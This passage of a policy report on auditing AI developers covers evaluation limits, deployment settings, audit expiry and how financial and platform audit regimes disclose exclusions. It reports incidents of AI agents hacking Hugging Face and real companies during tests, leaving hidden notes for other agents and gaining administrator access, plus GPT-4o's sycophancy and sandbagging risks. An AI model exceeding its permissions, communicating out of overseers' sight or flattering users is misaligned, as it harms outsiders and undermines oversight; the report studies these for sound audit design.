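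METR faced the same limit with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when it had to rely on OpenAI's word about pressure on the model's reasoning. METR concluded that the model was low-risk partly because its "training incentives" had not changed in any risk-critical way. An auditor can now ask for more than an assurance, because a developer that can scan its past training runs can share the results.

Whether such a gap is material depends on what the developer claims. Anthropic's graders had access to the models' reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, a much larger share than at OpenAI. But Redwood Research noted that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on monitoring that reasoning, so the mistake weakened the report's conclusions less than one might expect from the 8% figure.

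### Leaked test questions

Test questions and their answers can also get into the training data, which is known as contamination. The model can then repeat an answer it has already seen. On a hacking test, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, but on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, it can make the model look safer. Auditors should therefore worry more about leaks from refusal tests.

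An auditor who has the training data can search it for the test questions, although a plain text search may miss reworded copies. Otherwise, the auditor has to infer from the model's behavior whether a text was in the training data. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the accurate methods need some access to the model's internals. For example, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the auditor can see the probability the model assigns to each token. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

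*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Lau et al., 2026) describes a method for detecting training texts that needs only the model's answers. It estimates the missing word probabilities from the text the model generates, using about a third as many queries as a simpler approach. On commercial models, it caught only 42% of the training texts on average, while wrongly flagging 5% of other texts.

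If 100 of a test's 1,000 questions had leaked, an auditor working at those rates would flag 42 of them, miss the other 58, and also flag 45 clean questions. The auditor couldn't say which questions to throw out. But 87 flags would be well above the 50 expected from a clean test, so if the error rates hold for that kind of question, the auditor could report that some questions had probably leaked.

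### The case for testing only the finished model

Developers can fairly reply that an audit based mainly on API access is the cheapest kind Brundage and colleagues describe, requires them to share few secrets, and still catches a lot. AuditBench's investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat, and in 60 of 64 runs it found models that withheld information when users might harm animals.

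For some questions, looking inside a model helps little. Goyal and colleagues estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Seeing the model's internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while giving the auditor a larger analysis program reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. They used small artificial models, but the reason should apply more widely. The difference depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without seeing the internals.

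Training records are also enormous. If the guess of ten trillion tokens is right, one person reading day and night would need more than 50,000 years to get through that run's data. Software can search the records, but only for things someone has thought to look for. In one of Egler and colleagues' harmful fine-tunes, the data contained no visible hint of a problem.

Records of the reward don't show what a model learned from it either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the AI learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. An auditor who only read the reward rule or tested the AI on the original levels would find nothing wrong. But an auditor who examined the training levels could notice that the coin was always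 in the same place, then move it and see what the AI did.

### Which claims survive

| Claim | If the auditor saw nothing of the training | Training evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| "In three weeks of API testing, we found no reliable help with new cyberattacks" | Survives, because it only describes what the auditor found | None needed |
| "The model's average answers differ little between two groups" | Survives if the questions resemble real use | Usually none |
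| "The model answers fewer than 2% of harmful requests" | Survives only on the stated assumptions that the questions didn't leak and that the model treats tests like real use | A search of the training data for the questions |
| "The model can't do this dangerous task" | Much weaker, because the model may be underperforming | The developer's methods for drawing out the ability; evidence that the model's reasoning is honest |
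| "Monitors can rely on the model's reasoning" | Doesn't survive | A record of what each grader could see |
| "The developer kept certain data out of training" | Doesn't survive; testing might expose a breach but can't confirm compliance | The data, or the filter's records |
| "The model has no hidden goal" | Doesn't survive, and is doubtful even with full access | Training data and reward rules, to suggest what to test |

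An auditor can improve on the weaker rows without reading everything. Searching for test questions and listing what each grader could see are narrow tasks that a developer can run on its own machines while the auditor watches. A random sample of training episodes also helps. If 0.1% of episodes have a fault, a sample of 3,000 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one episode per million has a fault, the auditor would need a sample of about three million for the same chance, and would still have to recognize the fault.

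## What is missed when deployment settings and internal use are left out

An auditor who had read every training record would know how the developer made a model, but not what customers get when they use it. Customers use the model through a system prompt, filters, tools, permissions and their own accounts. Any of these can affect the answers, and the developer can change most of them in an afternoon without retraining the model.

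Developers seldom publish how much difference deployment settings make. One exception is a test OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which measures how readily a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking evaluation. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and harness (the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its actions). OpenAI made the measurement itself, and "can" suggests a best case.

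Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 tests without its product settings, and those settings cut the rate a hundredfold. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests on the product would have about a 60% chance of seeing no misbehavior, and might attribute that result to the model rather than the settings. If the developer later used the same model in-house without those settings, the audit result would badly understate how often it misbehaves.

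### The version people use

On April 5, 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers. Meta said in the same sentence that the score came from "an experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second. The standard version ranked 32nd on April 12. Score differences on the leaderboard are often marginal, so the drop in quality may be smaller than the 30-place gap suggests.

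AI blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized its Maverick model to suit human preferences. The released version was also called "Maverick", so auditors can avoid this confusion by recording the exact version they tested. Meta's head of generative AI blamed uneven results elsewhere on services that were still adjusting their setups, so test results from one company's servers may not hold on another's.

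Settings can also change after release. Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI said that nobody had authorized the change.

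Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of why Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler that July. xAI said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 brought outdated instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours. It traced the behavior to a few lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". An audit that ended on July 6 could have been accurate in every detail and still have missed this behavior, because the update came a day later.

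New training changed the behavior of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, but customers saw the same product name throughout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, completed on April 25, 2025, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Late that Sunday it edited the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. Customers therefore had at least three configurations in under a week. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

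Two customers may get different behavior even on the same day. OpenAI found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, and an auditor's new test account would have no such memory. OpenAI also has a "trusted access" program through which security teams can apply to use its models for defensive work, so a test from an ordinary account may reveal little about what those teams can do.

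### Systems no customer was using

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. For the hacking test they were taking, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses in its products. OpenAI (2026) explained at the time that it did this to measure the most the models could do. This is a sound reason to switch safeguards off, but doing so leaves the test environment as almost the only thing protecting outsiders.

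Before the incident, OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. An auditor could have sampled that monitoring and correctly reported that it worked, even though it didn't cover the evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though it is easier to catch an incident after studying it.

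An earlier warning came on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared software store. An internal team noticed similar messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident on July 5 didn't understand how significant the messages were. An auditor examining internal use in June might have found the May observations and asked who had been told, while an auditor examining only ChatGPT would have had no reason to look for them.

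Even the independent investigation had a narrow scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). By OpenAI's timeline, this left out the warnings in May and the events of July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of both.

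OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations. The prompt said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

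The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble that month. It deliberately turned internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off for 122 runs of seven models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't show how much the filters would have prevented, because they include no matching runs with the filters on.

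| What was running | Settings | Would an audit limited to released products have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Reduced refusals; no product filters; no monitoring of reasoning | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same OpenAI evaluation | The same | The model perhaps, but not with these settings |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Usual safety training; no product filters or monitoring; internet open by mistake | The model, but not these settings or the partner's environment |
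| Claude Mythos 5, one run | The same | The model, if "released" includes restricted access; not the settings |
| Anthropic's research test model, one run | The same | No |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Filters off and internet on, deliberately | No, because a government body was running them |

Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did in these runs. If so, an auditor of the product could have correctly reported in May that the filters stop this behavior, even though a model without the filters had broken into a real company a few weeks earlier. The claim is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR when it published.

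Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have helped, because a random sample of 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including any of the six. Trying to open an outside website from one of the affected machines would have exposed the problem in a minute. For internal use, it is therefore often better to test the settings directly before reading transcripts.

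An auditor in Illinois has to consider internal use anyway, because the developer's framework must address it. But a developer could argue that testing a model isn't "using" it. The contract should name evaluations, including those that partners host, since both companies' worst incidents of the summer happened during tests.

### When an audit expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a little under a year, about one every ten weeks. An auditor who tested the model once a year, on the day a new version launched, would have had a current result for perhaps a fifth of the year.

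The auditor can at least make the expiry visible. The report on Pellworth's consumer app might read:

"We tested version 4.2 in the consumer app from March 3 to March 21, 2029, with filter set 12, memory off and no tools. This finding lapses if Pellworth changes the weights, loosens a filter, or lets the model act outside the conversation. The finding stands after any change to the system prompt only if the model passes our test again."

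Pellworth would have to tell the auditor about each of these changes, and the auditor would have to tell readers when the finding had lapsed. If the finding lapsed with every edit, it would soon be useless, and readers would learn to ignore the warnings. But exempting "minor" edits would be risky, because the lines xAI blamed would have looked minor to most people. Rerunning a test after each edit is a reasonable compromise, since the test can be automated and takes little work to repeat.

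Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, extra reviews after big events such as a release or a serious incident, and continuous automated monitoring of live settings. A new model alone calls for an extra review. AISI found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so an older model's results would have been a poor guide to its behavior.

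The July update to Grok shows why live settings need frequent checks. A weekly automated test would have had about a 10% chance of running while the bad instructions were live, and a daily test about a 67% chance. A test every 12 hours would have run at least once. Any test would also have needed questions that brought out the behavior, and these should come from accounts the developer can't recognize.

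### Auditing the changes instead

Developers can object that there are too many configurations to audit. Three model versions, four filter settings, five sets of tools, memory on or off, and four account types would give Pellworth 480 combinations, even before any business customer writes its own system prompt. If an auditor spent a day on each, the developer would have replaced most of them before the auditor finished.

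There may be thousands of configurations, and no auditor should promise to test them all. The usual reply is that the auditor can instead examine the controls over changes: who can alter a setting, who has to approve the change, what tests come before it, and how quickly the company can undo it. All the configurations should come through a few such processes.

The auditor should start from a record of what changed on the live systems, not from the company's list of approvals. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 got around xAI's existing review. A change like that has no approval form, so an auditor who carefully checked a sample of 50 forms would miss it.

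For each change in the sample, the auditor can check that someone other than its author approved it and that the tests came before the launch. Comparing the settings now in use with the ones the company approved is also worthwhile. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts. Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed in July didn't appear in the history of those published prompts. He thought xAI's manual process for updating them was inadequate. An auditor relying on the published prompts would have read the wrong instructions.

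Some controls are easy to check because they set a numerical limit. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could check the response times for every such alert from the past three months. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. To check this, the auditor would need a full list of those runs, ideally from computing records, because a list from the monitoring system would leave out the runs that nobody monitored.

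An audit of controls can miss unreviewed changes, and a single such change was enough to cause the incident at xAI. If the auditor samples 60 changes and finds that all went through review, it is unlikely that more than about 5% of changes skipped it. But for a company that makes 2,000 changes a year, 5% could mean as many as 100 unreviewed changes.

A change can go through review and still be bad. OpenAI put the GPT-4o update through automated tests, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some experts said it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. An auditor of the process could have confirmed every step without learning that the update was sycophantic.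 It therefore makes sense to also test a few configurations directly, choosing the most widely used ones and those that give the model the most power to act.

Controls also work only on the kinds of change they cover. In May 2025 xAI promised stricter review of changes to Grok's prompt, but it attributed the July failure to a code update elsewhere in the system. In April 2025 tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that the company was also adjusting the model in other ways. An auditor who checks only prompt edits would miss such adjustments, so the audit also has to include code, weights and filters.

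When a customer such as a hospital writes its own system prompt and connects the model to patient records, it creates a configuration that the developer hasn't approved or tested. The developer's change controls don't apply to it, so the hospital will have to test it before use and again whenever the hospital or the developer changes something.

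## How other audit regimes report exclusions, and with what results

A hospital that builds on a developer's model needs to know what the developer hasn't checked, so that it can check those things itself. Companies that outsource their payroll or data storage need the same information about their suppliers, and accountants have a standard way of reporting it. American securities regulators, the European Union and New York City have each handled exclusions differently, and anyone designing an audit of AI developers can learn from the results.

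### Suppliers left out of SOC reports

System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports are auditors' reports on companies that provide services to other companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for them. A company that commissions one usually has suppliers, and it can choose whether the auditor examines them. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls, and the opinion covers both companies, as Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves the supplier's controls out.

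The report still has to mention a carved-out supplier's work. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, the company must describe what the supplier does and what types of controls it expects the supplier to have. It also describes how it monitors the supplier. Suppose Pellworth keeps its weights in a cloud company's data center. Its report might explain that the cloud company destroys discarded disks and controls who enters the building, and that Pellworth reads the cloud company's own audit report every year. Pellworth's auditor would check that someone reads that report, but wouldn't check the disposal of disks or the building's security. A customer worried about either would at least know to ask for the cloud company's report.

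Schellman, an audit firm, suggests checking the supplier's report for whether the opinion was clean, which failures the auditor noted and what the supplier expects its customers to do. Under either method, the company has to list the controls it assumes its customers run. Pellworth might assume that every hospital cancels the access keys of departing staff. If a hospital leaves those keys active because nobody there read the list, Pellworth's clean opinion is still correct.

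Lorraine's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide from a compliance software vendor, notes that the inclusive method is not commonly used. The method requires the supplier to let in another company's auditor, and a cloud company with thousands of customers has little reason to agree.

Carve-outs suit the companies that pay for SOC reports, but there is little public evidence on how well they serve readers. Companies normally show the reports only to customers and their auditors, often under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't collect enough of them to find out whether customers followed up on the exclusions.

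The AICPA doesn't offer this choice in all its examinations. A comparison published by the Department of Labor (2022) describes an AICPA examination of a company's whole cybersecurity program. In that examination, management is responsible for every control, including those a third party performs, and must describe them all. This may be a better model for the security of weights, because stolen weights do as much harm whether an intruder copies them from a supplier's building or the developer's.

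A carve-out would work well enough in an AI audit for a large cloud provider, which probably already has an audit report. It is riskier for a small specialist supplier such as Irregular, which hosted the tests where Anthropic's models got onto the open internet by mistake. If an auditor had carved Irregular out and nobody else had audited its test environments, readers would have had no report on them. A carve-out is also no use for the developer's own training runs, because no other company is responsible for them.

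### Newly bought businesses under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 of the act requires the management of listed American companies to assess internal controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. But a company that buys a business in November may not be able to assess the new business's controls by the end of December.

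Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore let management leave the new business out, on conditions set out in the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007). Management must identify the business and indicate how significant it is to the company's accounts. The omission can't last beyond one year from the purchase or affect more than one annual report. The company must still disclose any material change the purchase makes to its own controls. These are the staff's views and not formal rules.

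The SEC's *Disclosure Controls and Procedures* specifies that the permission covers only the assessment of internal control over financial reporting. The new business's sales and debts still go into the audited accounts, so readers get some independent check on the business from the start.

A one-year limit on excluding an acquired business is much better than no limit, but investors may still wait nearly two years for any conclusion about the business's controls. If a company buys a business on January 2, 2028, it can leave the business out of its December 31, 2028 assessment, because that date is within a year of the purchase. The next assessment is not due until December 31, 2029.

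Some companies also have to include an entity in their accounts with neither the right nor the practical ability to assess its controls. For certain entities that existed before December 15, 2003, the SEC's staff let management leave these controls out of its assessment, but asked it to disclose that it hadn't evaluated them and that its conclusion didn't cover them. The company should also give key subtotals for these entities, such as assets, revenue and net income, so that an investor can work out that the unexamined part brings in, say, 4% of revenue but 30% of profit. When certain mergers leave management unable to produce any assessment, the SEC's *Internal Control over Financial Reporting* asks the company to explain why and how the merger affected its ability to produce one.

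*Costs and Benefits of Internal Control Audits* (Kravet, McVay and Weber, 2018) linked companies' use of the acquisition exemption to negative stock returns and lower returns on investment. Companies that used it were also more likely to write down the value of their acquisitions and to correct their published accounts later, and their financial reporting was of lower quality overall.

These findings don't show that skipping the assessment caused the trouble. Managers may be more likely to skip it when the new business already has serious problems, or when they have too few accountants to deal with it. But the exclusion is a warning in either case, so a reader who only wants to know which companies to worry about doesn't need to settle this. We don't yet know how strong a warning it would be at an AI developer.

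The exemption would suit a developer that buys a start-up, or one that releases a model three weeks before the audit ends. It would work less well for a developer that releases a major model every four months, because there will always be a new one that the auditor hasn't reached. Each exclusion would expire on schedule, but by then customers might have moved on to the next model, in which case most of them would never use an audited one.

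Size is also harder to measure. Accountants can use revenue or assets, but an auditor of Pellworth would have to choose among the share of requests, the share of computing power and perhaps the number of systems a model can control. Pellworth's internal agents would look small by share of requests and perhaps very large by the number of systems they can control.

### Unaudited obligations under the Digital Services Act

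The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditor gives a separate opinion on each obligation, and Google (2025) lists the possible opinions as "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

Article 37 of the act also requires an audit report to explain the circumstances and reasons if auditors can't audit something or can't reach an opinion, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The audit report published by X (2024) has a question near the front on whether the audit assessed all the obligations that applied. The answer is "No", followed by an explanation that the report omits obligations for which there was insufficient evidence.

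Article 42 of the DSA lets platforms remove confidential information from an audit report before publishing it, but they must give the European Commission the complete version. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that this allows a platform to redact a finding but doesn't allow an auditor to skip the work.

*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) tabulates the conclusions of the first 19 audits, which came out in late 2024. Its figures add up to 1,305 obligations that applied to the platforms. Auditors reached no verdict on 110 of them, or about 8%. For ten of the platforms, they reached a verdict on every applicable obligation.

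| Platform | Obligations that applied | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive | Share without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 80 | 0 | 30 | 38% |
| AliExpress | 78 | 19 | 0 | 24% |
| Facebook | 66 | 14 | 0 | 21% |
| Instagram | 68 | 14 | 0 | 21% |
| Zalando | 87 | 0 | 18 | 21% |
| Bing | 32 | 0 | 3 | 9% |
| TikTok | 70 | 6 | 0 | 9% |
| LinkedIn | 69 | 0 | 4 | 6% |
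| X | 83 | 0 | 2 | 2% |
| The other ten | 672 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The inconclusive results came from a lack of evidence, often because of poor records. LinkedIn, for instance, had no documented inventory of the processes and systems behind its transparency reports, and the auditor could not design another test because those processes and systems were too complex. Someone auditing an AI developer might have the same trouble with a training run that the developer put together in a hurry.

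The other 53 gaps are harder to defend. The accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating them and might hold contrary evidence. EY also wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work. The 14 included some of the duties that worried the regulator most, such as assessing and reducing the platform's risks to society and protecting children.

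EY was following an industry position. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. He suspects the firms fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

The fear has some basis. FTI Consulting, which audited X and didn't belong to the coalition, found that X complied with its duty to give researchers access to public data, although the European Commission, in its preliminary charges, accused X of breaching that duty. But the Commission describes these audits as one source of information among several, and gives auditors a special role in assessing compliance "early on". An auditor could report what it found and add that an investigation is under way. Auditors have a duty to explain gaps,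 but an explanation doesn't necessarily justify the gap. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly lets auditors skip an obligation because the Commission is investigating it, and his reading seems the better one.

X's next audit shows how leaving out obligations under investigation can make the record misleading. FTI had given X negative opinions on parts of its duties to assess and reduce risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired BDO, a member of the coalition. BDO gave no conclusions on the obligations under investigation. X's negative findings fell from nine in the first round to none in the second, so someone who looked only at these counts would think that X had fixed everything.

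*Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by KPMG, which also audits platforms under the DSA, compares 23 reports from the second round of audits. Auditors could not reach a conclusion on the main duty to assess risks in 18% of the reports where it applied. The figure was 24% for one of the duties to give researchers access to data.

KPMG's headline result is that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. In each round, the positive, partly positive and negative shares add up to 100%, so these figures leave out the obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. Leaving them out can make a platform look much more compliant. In Zornetta's figures, Booking.com complied with 33 of the 50 obligations on which auditors gave an opinion, or 66%, but with only 41% of the 80 that applied to it.

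Auditors also disagreed about how a gap in the audit should affect the overall opinion. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because of the number of open investigations. BDO cited the same reason for giving X a negative overall opinion, even though its opinions on individual obligations were all positive or positive with comments. Under financial auditing standards, a gap alone can't justify an adverse opinion, so EY's choice is closer to normal practice.

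Auditors also labelled the same obligations differently. The Commission's detailed rules on researchers' access to data took effect only after the audit period, so about half the platforms' reports marked the related obligations "not applicable", while the other reports gave opinions on them. A reader comparing two platforms could mistake the different labels for a difference in the platforms' conduct.

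In its audit of YouTube, EY said it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". This may be the most important exclusion, because YouTube would be a very different service without its recommendation algorithm. The statement appears under "Inherent limitations", so someone who checked only the opinions on each obligation would miss it. Holznagel found similar statements in the audits by KPMG and Deloitte.

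OpenAI, a frontier developer, will soon be subject to these audits. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). These duties include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' mental health. If ChatGPT's auditor copied EY's statement about algorithms, the audit would exclude the model, which is nearly the whole product. If auditors in Illinois copied the practice on investigations, an audit could leave out a serious incident that the developer had just suffered.

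Readers also need to be able to find the gaps in a published report. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of DSA documents, which matches only exact words. Auditors and analysts have called the same kind of gap a "disclaimer", "no conclusion", "inconclusive" and "unable to conclude", so a search for one of these terms would probably miss many passages that use the others.

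### Silent employers in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

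The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that treats a software score as one factor among several may conclude that the law doesn't apply, without having to tell anyone.

The city's rules are much stricter about small exclusions within an audit than about an employer leaving out its entire hiring system, which a job seeker would not learn about. An auditor may leave a group out of the bias calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must justify the exclusion and state how many applicants were in the group and how they fared, even if there were only 14.

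Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Each of the 373 employers without an audit report may have used no such software, used it but honestly judged it to be outside the law, posted a report that the students couldn't find, or broken the law. The researchers couldn't tell these cases apart from outside, so they couldn't calculate how many employers complied, a result they call "null compliance".

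The few published audits may also be unrepresentative. In nearly all of them, every group's selection rate was at least 80% of the highest group's, a common rule of thumb for fairness. Most hiring tools may be this even-handed, but an employer whose audit went badly could also decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool and publish nothing.

The lack of disclosure also caused trouble for regulators. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller's office (2025) reviewed the city consumer protection department's enforcement of the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of these might turn out to be lawful, but a public list of the companies covered by the law would have left the regulator much less to argue about.

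The EU avoids most of this problem because the Commission itself decides which platforms the extra duties apply to and publishes their names. When KPMG collected the second round of reports, it could see that two designated services, Temu and XNXX, hadn't published theirs. Nobody could make a similar list of missing audits in New York City.

AI developers in Illinois can't decide whether the law covers them, but they do decide whether an update is big enough to need a new public report. If no report follows, the developer may have judged the update minor, or may never have considered the question. Outsiders can't tell which, and neither can the state unless it asks.

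### Visibility, time limits and size

| Regime | Can a reader see the exclusion? | Does it expire? | Does the reader learn its size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC carve-out | Yes, with access to the report | No, it can recur every year | Only from a description of the supplier's work |
| Sarbanes-Oxley acquisition exemption | Yes, management identifies the business | Yes, after one year and one annual report | Yes, relative to the company's accounts |
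| Digital Services Act | Yes for each obligation, but general caveats are easy to miss | No, it can last as long as an investigation | Only by counting obligations, which treats them all as equal |
| Local Law 144, small groups | Yes, in the published summary | No, the auditor can repeat it every year | Yes, as a number of applicants |
| Local Law 144, tools the employer considers outside the law | No | No | No |

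Only the Sarbanes-Oxley exemption does well in all three columns, but it also covers the easiest case. Investors usually know about a material acquisition before they read the annual report, and nobody doubts that management will eventually be able to assess the business. An AI developer that refuses to show its reward signals may have no plan to show them next year either. With a time limit, the auditor would then have to get access or stop giving a clean opinion.

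The DSA sets no time limit. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, and its inquiry into how X manages risks was still open two years later. Albert warns that auditors could keep withholding their conclusions through years of appeals.

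## What a statement of excluded parts should contain

The Illinois act doesn't require an audit report to list what the auditor left out. Readers have to infer the omissions from the report's description of the methodology and the nature of the information reviewed.

A description of what an auditor reviewed can easily fail to show what was left out. Suppose Pellworth, the invented developer, ran eleven sets of safety tests and gave its auditor the records of three. If the auditor writes "we reviewed records of safety tests", that correctly describes the nature of the information, but a reader who doesn't already know about the other eight sets won't notice that they are missing.

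Auditing standards may require auditors to explain some exclusions. The Illinois General Assembly requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted standards, and financial auditors who qualify an opinion for lack of evidence have to explain why. But nobody has settled which standards apply to an AI audit, and the duty to explain might not cover parts that the auditor and developer agreed to exclude before the work began.

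The act is more specific about redactions. The developer, not the auditor, must describe and justify each one as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the removed text for at least five years. "Two paragraphs on internal security, removed to protect cybersecurity" might meet the requirement to describe and justify, even if the paragraphs said that nobody had tested that security.

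State officials don't automatically see more than the public does. The developer sends them the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer can redact it on the same grounds. However, the legislature exempted any unredacted audit report in the state's possession, along with the auditor's working papers, from public records requests, so it apparently expected the state to receive some of these documents. A developer can therefore give the state a fuller version with little risk that a competitor will get it through a records request.

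### California's limitations clause

California has come closer to requiring an exclusion statement. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces a law, enacted in September 2026, that covers auditors of the controls a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, these auditors must register with the state, and their reports must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The auditor signs a statement that the audit followed the law, and a violation can lead to removal from the register.

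AB 1405 doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. It would probably apply to the voluntary audits under SB 813, because the two laws describe an audit in nearly the same words, but it wouldn't apply to an audit of compliance with the Illinois act.

The auditor does not have to give the report to anyone except the audited company. The company will already know about many of the gaps and will have caused some of them. A hospital that wants to read about them has to ask the company for a copy. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, but they are unlikely to notice that a report they have never seen omits a limitation.

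The clause also covers only matters "within the scope". If Pellworth blocks access to its internal agents partway through an audit that was meant to include them, the auditor has to describe the gap. But if Pellworth and the auditor agree at the start to examine only the consumer app, the agents were never in scope, and the auditor can write "the consumer app" under scope and list no limitation. A developer that expects trouble with its agents is therefore better off negotiating their exclusion before it signs the contract.

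The law treats a licensed accountant's report as meeting the content requirements if it "addresses the subject matter required by this chapter" and the accountant follows professional standards, including those of the AICPA. It isn't clear whether "subject matter" includes the limitations. An accountant would probably have to disclose important missing evidence anyway under the profession's own rules, but the disclosure might look quite different from another auditor's. The state's accountancy board investigates violations by accountants.

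### What evaluation reports leave out

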